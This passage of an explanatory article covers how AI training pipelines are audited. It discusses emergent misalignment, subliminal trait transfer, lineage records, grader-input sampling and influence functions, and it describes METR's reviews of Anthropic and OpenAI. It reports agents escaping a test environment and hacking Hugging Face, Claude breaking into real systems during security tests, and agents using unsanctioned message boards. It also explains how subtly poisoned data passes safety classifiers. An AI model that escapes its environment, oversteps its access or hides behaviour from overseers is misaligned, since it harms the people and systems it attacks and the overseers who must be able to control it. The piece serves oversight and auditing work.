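| Bad medical advice | 75.8% | 95.5% |
| Good medical advice | 18.3% | 0% |
| Risky financial advice | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Prudent financial advice | 48.8% | 0% |

The classifiers could recognise dangerous advice, although Llama Guard seems to have reacted partly to the subject. Neither classifier could distinguish the false facts that misaligned the model from those that didn't. A fact-checker would have found errors in both versions, but wouldn't have known from them which was dangerous.

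The Anthropic study *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model. Adding clean data can make poisoned data more harmful, according to *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026).

Li and colleagues dispute the idea that a general "toxic persona" explains emergent misalignment. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training examples in the model's activations. Prompts closer to the training examples tended to receive more malicious answers after that training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They found no such pattern when they prompted a model to adopt an evil persona.

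They also changed the format of some of the data while keeping its content, for example by turning medical advice into computer code. Misalignment fell by about half on average, even though a reader would have found the same bad advice in both versions.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that activations from before fine-tuning could help predict which prompts would bring out misaligned answers. This helps explain the effect, but it doesn't give auditors a test for dangerous data. They could measure the distance from a prompt to a harmless dataset in the same way, so they would still need to know whether training on that dataset causes misalignment at all. The persona explanation may also be partly right, since a model could learn a general tendency that appears most strongly on prompts similar to its training prompts.

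### Comparing the student before and after training

If a developer has kept the student's original weights, an auditor may be able to find a trait that nobody could see in the data. The simplest way is to ask both versions the same questions, but the result depends on which questions and prompts the auditor uses. Nief and colleagues trained one student to continue number sequences under its default system prompt. It named wolves 50% of the time with that prompt and 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. When Feng and colleagues asked students for their favourite animal in one word, many answered "Qwen", the name of the model, yet mentioned the teacher's favourite in everyday answers such as stories.

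Comparing the models' internals can help when the auditor doesn't know which trait to ask about. In earlier work, differences in activations exposed a preference for cats that a model had learned from lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports identifying traits without training data, using the change in a student's weights and directions for words computed from the base model. But how the teacher was created may affect what the auditor can find. When Hadley and Gultepe translated activation differences into words, they got "cats" or "eagle" for students of steered teachers but mostly irrelevant words for students of prompted teachers.

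This kind of comparison works best when the fine-tuning was narrow and the earlier version didn't have the trait. If the base model had already acquired a preference for owls from the same teacher's data, both versions would have it and the comparison would show no change. If the developer had trained on several datasets between the two versions, even a clear difference would not identify which dataset caused it.

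### What to record about the data

An auditor needs to know which model wrote the data and which base model it came from. The shared base makes subliminal learning more likely, but it also gives the auditor a way to detect it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the system prompt s that minimises the average of

−log p(y | x, s),

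where p is the base model's probability of writing reply y to request x. With enough unfiltered data, the best prompt is the one the teacher actually had. Their search can only approximate this, but it produced a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, and described a "profound love for cats" in one case. The data therefore did contain evidence of the trait, but extracting it required the model that had written them.

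The record should also include the teacher's system prompt, its earlier fine-tuning and any known traits. An auditor should test for related traits as well as the known ones, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can acquire a related trait, such as a preference for a different colour, more strongly than the teacher's own.

A model can also pass on a trait by selecting or scoring training data that it didn't write. In logit-linear selection, researchers pass on a bias by choosing pairs from an existing preference dataset, so people could have written every answer. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can also pass to a model through an AI judge's scores, though only in some of the combinations its researchers tried. In preliminary experiments without a teacher model, described in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on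 Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed models' favourite animals by training the models on random numbers and leaving selected numbers out of the objective. A record that listed only the source of those numbers would correctly name a random number generator, but it would not show that selected numbers had been left out.

The record also has to connect each dataset to the training runs that used it, because the same examples can have different effects in a different mixture or under a different training method. Developers can't list traits they haven't noticed yet, but these connections let them find the affected models later. If a developer discovers that a teacher model passed on a fault through numbers, there will be no word like "goblin" to search for, so the developer will need to know which student models trained on that teacher's output.

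## How are training pipelines audited, and by whom?

Auditing a training pipeline, the whole sequence of data, code, rewards and settings that produces a model, depends on records of how models were trained. For example, a developer who learns that a teacher model passed on a fault can find the affected student models only if someone recorded which models trained on the teacher's output. With such records, the developer's own staff can run many useful checks in hours or weeks. Outsiders can run these checks only if the developer gives them access.

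### Recording what produced each model

Lineage records link each model to its starting weights, datasets, training code version, rewards and graders, and settings. The developer can also store a hash of each file, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents that changes if even one character is altered. An investigator who later finds a copy of a dataset can recompute its hash to check whether it matches the one recorded for training.

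Suppose a developer discovers that version 7 of a reward favoured overconfident explanations. According to the records, model A trained with version 7 and then wrote part of dataset 12, which was used to train models B and C. B and C may therefore be overconfident too, although neither trained with the faulty reward. An investigator who started with an overconfident answer from C could follow the same links back to the reward.

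Version numbers identify the code that ran but not the text it passed to the grader, so they would not have been enough to expose the errors in which graders received a model's reasoning. A developer who wants to be able to check for such errors later has to keep that text, or at least a random sample of it.

### Reading what the reward received

The simplest check is to read some of those inputs. Redwood Research suggests that looking at 100 random samples would probably have caught the error that affected about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. If an error affects a share p of episodes, the probability that n random samples include at least one of them is

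1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8%, as in Mythos Preview | over 99.9% | 36 |
| 1.5%, as in GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01%, the upper limit for the earlier error in Claude Opus 4.6 | 1% | about 30,000 |

Auditors can read fewer than 30,000 inputs if they choose samples better. The rare error in Opus 4.6 was concentrated near the end of training, and Redwood Research suggests aiming some audits at the parts of training that influence a model most. If an error affects 0.01% of all episodes, and all the affected episodes fall in the last 1% of training, it affects 1% of the episodes there. An auditor who samples only from that part needs 299 inputs for a 95% chance of finding the error.

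It also makes sense to read at least one input from every training environment, because a bug in an environment's code may affect all its episodes. Redwood Research speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for making sure every environment kept the reasoning out.

Whoever reads the samples has to know how the pipeline is supposed to work. A reader who finds a model's reasoning in a grader's input won't report it unless they know it shouldn't be there. Even if 100 samples contain no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. A developer also may not have representative episodes to sample until the first full training run, so the check may come too late for that model but still protect the next one.

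### Changing one thing and scoring it again

A reader can see that the reasoning reached a grader, but not whether it changed the score. Redwood Research therefore proposes an automated test that can run at scale. It takes a recorded attempt at a task, changes only the reasoning, and recomputes the reward. If the reward code always gives the same score to the same input, any change in the score shows that the reward depends on the reasoning.

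Language-model graders may give different scores to the same input, so the auditor must first measure this variation. Suppose a grader's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and access to the reasoning shifts them by 0.1 on average. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the average of n differences has a standard error of 1.4/√n. The auditor needs about 800 pairs of scores for a shift of 0.1 to be twice the standard error.

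If the auditor replaces one bland passage of reasoning with another, the score may stay the same even though the grader reads every word. An admission that the program fakes its results is more likely to change the score. The auditor can also put a unique string of characters in the reasoning and search the grader's input for it, which reveals the leak even if the reasoning doesn't affect the score.

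The same method works for unintended preferences. OpenAI's Nerdy reward gave higher scores to answers filled with goblins, but those answers may have differed from the rest in other ways. Adding a goblin to an answer and scoring it again would isolate the goblin's effect. An auditor would first have to suspect that goblins mattered, and would also have to decide whether the reward should respond to the change. A reward for politeness, for example, should fall when an auditor deletes "thank you".

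Redwood Research estimates that Anthropic would have needed a couple of person-weeks to build a process that caught faulty environments somewhat reliably before they were used in training. That is little work for a company that trains frontier models, although Redwood made the estimate without seeing Anthropic's code.

### Searching every record

Automated scans can cover every run, so they can find events so rare that reading a random sample would probably miss them. But they find only what they recognise, and it is hard to know what they missed.

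Anthropic used an AI agent in its first search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests, because it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The agent overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff came across the set while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

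The wider search that followed covered reinforcement learning environments and many tests unrelated to security. It found the four known incidents and no others, which is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the search was thorough. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The four incidents were also alike, because they all came from tests built by the same partner, which weakens the evidence further.

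The first stage of that search, a cheap scan for signs of internet access, discarded about 472 million transcripts. Staff could estimate what it missed by reading a random sample of them. If they read 3,000 and none showed internet access, the rate among the discarded transcripts would probably be below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 472,000 transcripts. Most of those would presumably be harmless, but a reader still couldn't rule out a fifth incident among them.

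### Tracing a behaviour to its cause

A model can behave badly and have a mistake in its pipeline without the mistake causing the behavior. The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspected stage or dataset.

The language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind did something close to this with Gemini in 2026. The researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and gave them only Gemini's usual supervised fine-tuning. They compared these models with the production models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The tests covered choices in ethical dilemmas, signs that a model suspected it was being tested, unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on a programming task. The researchers also used automated graders to assess answers to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users.

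The two kinds of model gave very similar results. To its surprise, the team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning combined. It cautions that other model families and later versions of Gemini may differ.

This is good evidence that the later stages weren't needed to produce the average behaviour the team measured. It does not identify which fine-tuning examples were responsible. If an earlier model wrote some of those examples, the rewards that shaped that model could still have influenced the behaviour. Averages could also hide a narrow habit, as they might have hidden OpenAI's goblins. Many of the problems flagged in the answers to users were probably false alarms, which would make two models look more alike than they are.

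Removing one part of a training pipeline at a time can mislead an investigator when several parts are each enough to cause a behaviour. Suppose a model flatters users in 40% of its answers after training on datasets A and B, in 40% with either one alone, and in 5% with neither. Removing either dataset alone changes nothing, so a careless investigator would conclude that neither causes the flattery. Testing every combination would avoid this mistake, but with 10 datasets it would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 training runs.

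Chance variation between training runs raises the cost of measuring a dataset's effect. If the rate of flattery has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across otherwise identical runs, an investigator needs eight runs with the dataset and eight without it for a 2-point effect to be twice the standard error. Few companies would pay to train a frontier model 16 times. They can use smaller models, but a small model may not respond to the same data in the same way.

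Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining. Let θ be the model's weights, n the number of training examples, L(z, θ) the model's error on example z, and f(θ) whatever the investigator wants to explain, such as the log-probability of a flattering answer. Removing z changes f by approximately

(1/n) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Each ∇ is a gradient, which lists how much a small change in each weight would alter the quantity written after it. The matrix H describes how the gradient of the average error changes as the weights change.

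The formula is easy to check on a model with a single weight w. Suppose training sets w to minimize the squared error in predicting 100 raters' scores, which makes w their average, 6. One rater gave a 10. With L = (w − z)²/2, the gradient for that rater is 6 − 10 = −4 and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the rater changes w by −4/100 = −0.04. The average of the other 99 scores is 590/99 ≈ 5.9596, so the actual change is about −0.0404.

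For a model with 8 billion weights, H has 64 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did this for models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). Anyone using their method still has to compute a gradient for every training example they consider.

Unreliable estimates are a bigger problem than the computation required. The formula assumes that training ended at a minimum of the error, which large networks rarely reach. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae et al., 2022) found that the estimates often fail to match what happens when researchers retrain a network without an example. They are much closer to the effect of removing the example while keeping the model near its trained weights and predictions. Influence scores are therefore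 most useful for choosing which examples to read or which datasets to remove in a real retraining experiment.

Reinforcement learning is even harder, because the model generates its own training examples. If a developer changes one reward, the model's later attempts change too, and the formula doesn't account for that. A high influence score also doesn't mean that an example is wrong. The pneumonia records with the most influence on the asthma rule might all have been accurate.

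### METR and Anthropic

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need a developer's data, code, documents and internal test results as well as the model. With these, they can examine how the developer built the system and design tests for its likely faults. For example, an auditor who reads that a reward includes users' thumbs-up ratings knows to test for flattery. One who learns that a hospital score predicts cost knows to ask for data on patients' health.

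Outsiders have had very different amounts of access, even at the same company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The three METR researchers saw only the company's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

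Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) spends a few pages on the training pipeline, arguing that the processes used to train the models it covers are "somewhat" unlikely to have produced pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. With only the report, the reviewers could judge that argument, but they couldn't sample what the graders received or rerun a reward calculation.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Even their modest access to internal material changed their view, since some examples in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than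 the public evidence suggested. Because their conclusion depends on the models' limited abilities, it will need revisiting as the models improve.

An earlier review had more visible consequences. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating research and development. METR then wrote an updated review and expected the company to revise the public report along the lines it described.

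Access has since increased a great deal. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators to help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". Six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), published on the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Anthropic can no longer veto what METR publishes, but it can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may state publicly whether it considers a redaction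 justified.

The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on the private version of the risk report and extensive other unpublished data. It agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Outside readers can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they have to take its word.

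Some critics doubt that METR's assessments deserve much weight. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that METR works from a research centre that also hosts AI company staff. Financial auditors face stricter rules on such ties. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic in print is some evidence of independence, but it doesn't resolve the concern about authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but banks cannot remove those examiners.

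Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. That seems right for a claim such as "the risk is low", but claims about a training pipeline can be much more definite. For example, an auditor with the logs from a training run could already test the claim that "no grader received the model's reasoning".

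### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI gave outsiders narrower access after its agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigated what the agents had done.

Goyal and colleagues use the case to show how little authority auditors have. In the only outside investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices over six days on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything in their report that wasn't already public.

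*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators' own account, is more positive. The investigators took no payment, received over a thousand unredacted transcripts and had enough computing capacity to analyse them quickly. They said the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report noted otherwise. They thought the exercise set an excellent precedent.

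METR (2026) acknowledges that the data did not capture all the activity connected with the attack, and that the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The researchers at OpenAI also couldn't query the main model, so they couldn't re-run it from chosen points with one detail changed. Anthropic learned a great deal from doing this with its own models when it investigated its own incidents.

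The agreement left out almost all of the training pipeline. Redwood Research notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. That history might show whether a reward had encouraged the behaviour, but it was out of scope, as were OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. The outsiders could describe in detail what the agents did in one week of July, but they could not examine how the agents had learned to do it.

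### What the law requires

Neither company had to give these investigators access. Existing legal duties mostly concern documents and vary considerably by jurisdiction.

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in regulating training data. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, must use training data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must record where the data came from, look for biases and gaps, and state what they assume the data measure. A rule like this would have required the developer of the hospital cost score to state that it was treating spending as a measure of illness, and someone might then have questioned that assumption. For most high-risk uses, however, the provider checks its own compliance. The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in November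 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses like hiring and credit.

Providers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of the content they used for training since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market before that date, the deadline is 2 August 2027. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine providers that don't comply. Providers must also document how they trained and tested their models and give the documents to regulators on request. A public summary of sources could help an outsider guess which biases to test for, but it would not have revealed the Nerdy reward or the text that reached a faulty grader.

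California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report "critical safety incidents" to the state. It doesn't require them to disclose training data or reward logs. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack on Hugging Face didn't trigger the reporting duty, because the law defines these incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents in that attack were taking an evaluation when they broke out of it.

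The United States relies on voluntary commitments at the federal level. Companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026. Anthropic cited that pledge when it announced METR's access in October. But the pledge alone doesn't determine what an auditor may see or should check.

### Trade secrets and privacy

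Companies have legitimate reasons to limit what auditors see. A reward function or data mixture can take years of expensive work to develop, and a competitor could copy it far more easily from a document than from a model's answers. Preference data may include conversations in which users discuss their health or marriages. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary query access has allowed outsiders to extract training data, copy a model's abilities and get around its safeguards. Anthropic says that some information relevant to safety could also help malicious actors.

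Casper and colleagues replied to this objection in 2024 by proposing technical, physical and legal safeguards. Auditors can work on the company's premises and machines, under contracts with penalties for leaks, as auditors in other industries do. METR's arrangement with Anthropic follows this model fairly closely, which weakens the claim that companies can't share such material at all. There is still disagreement about how much the auditors may publish. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while everyone has to rely on opaque judgement, and the November redactions are a good example of this problem.

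Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company that won't give an auditor access to a model's internals could offer more queries or more computing power instead. Their experiments support this substitution for measuring how differently a classifier treats two groups. But no number of queries to a finished model would reveal what text a grader received during training.

For some questions about a training pipeline, an auditor can often publish the answer without publishing the evidence. Suppose a company has promised to keep its model's reasoning out of the reward inputs, and it lets an auditor draw 30,000 of those inputs at random and count how many contain reasoning. Publishing the count would give competitors nothing useful and would not expose any user's conversation. The public would learn whether the company kept its promise, provided that the auditor chose the samples and the logs were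 complete.
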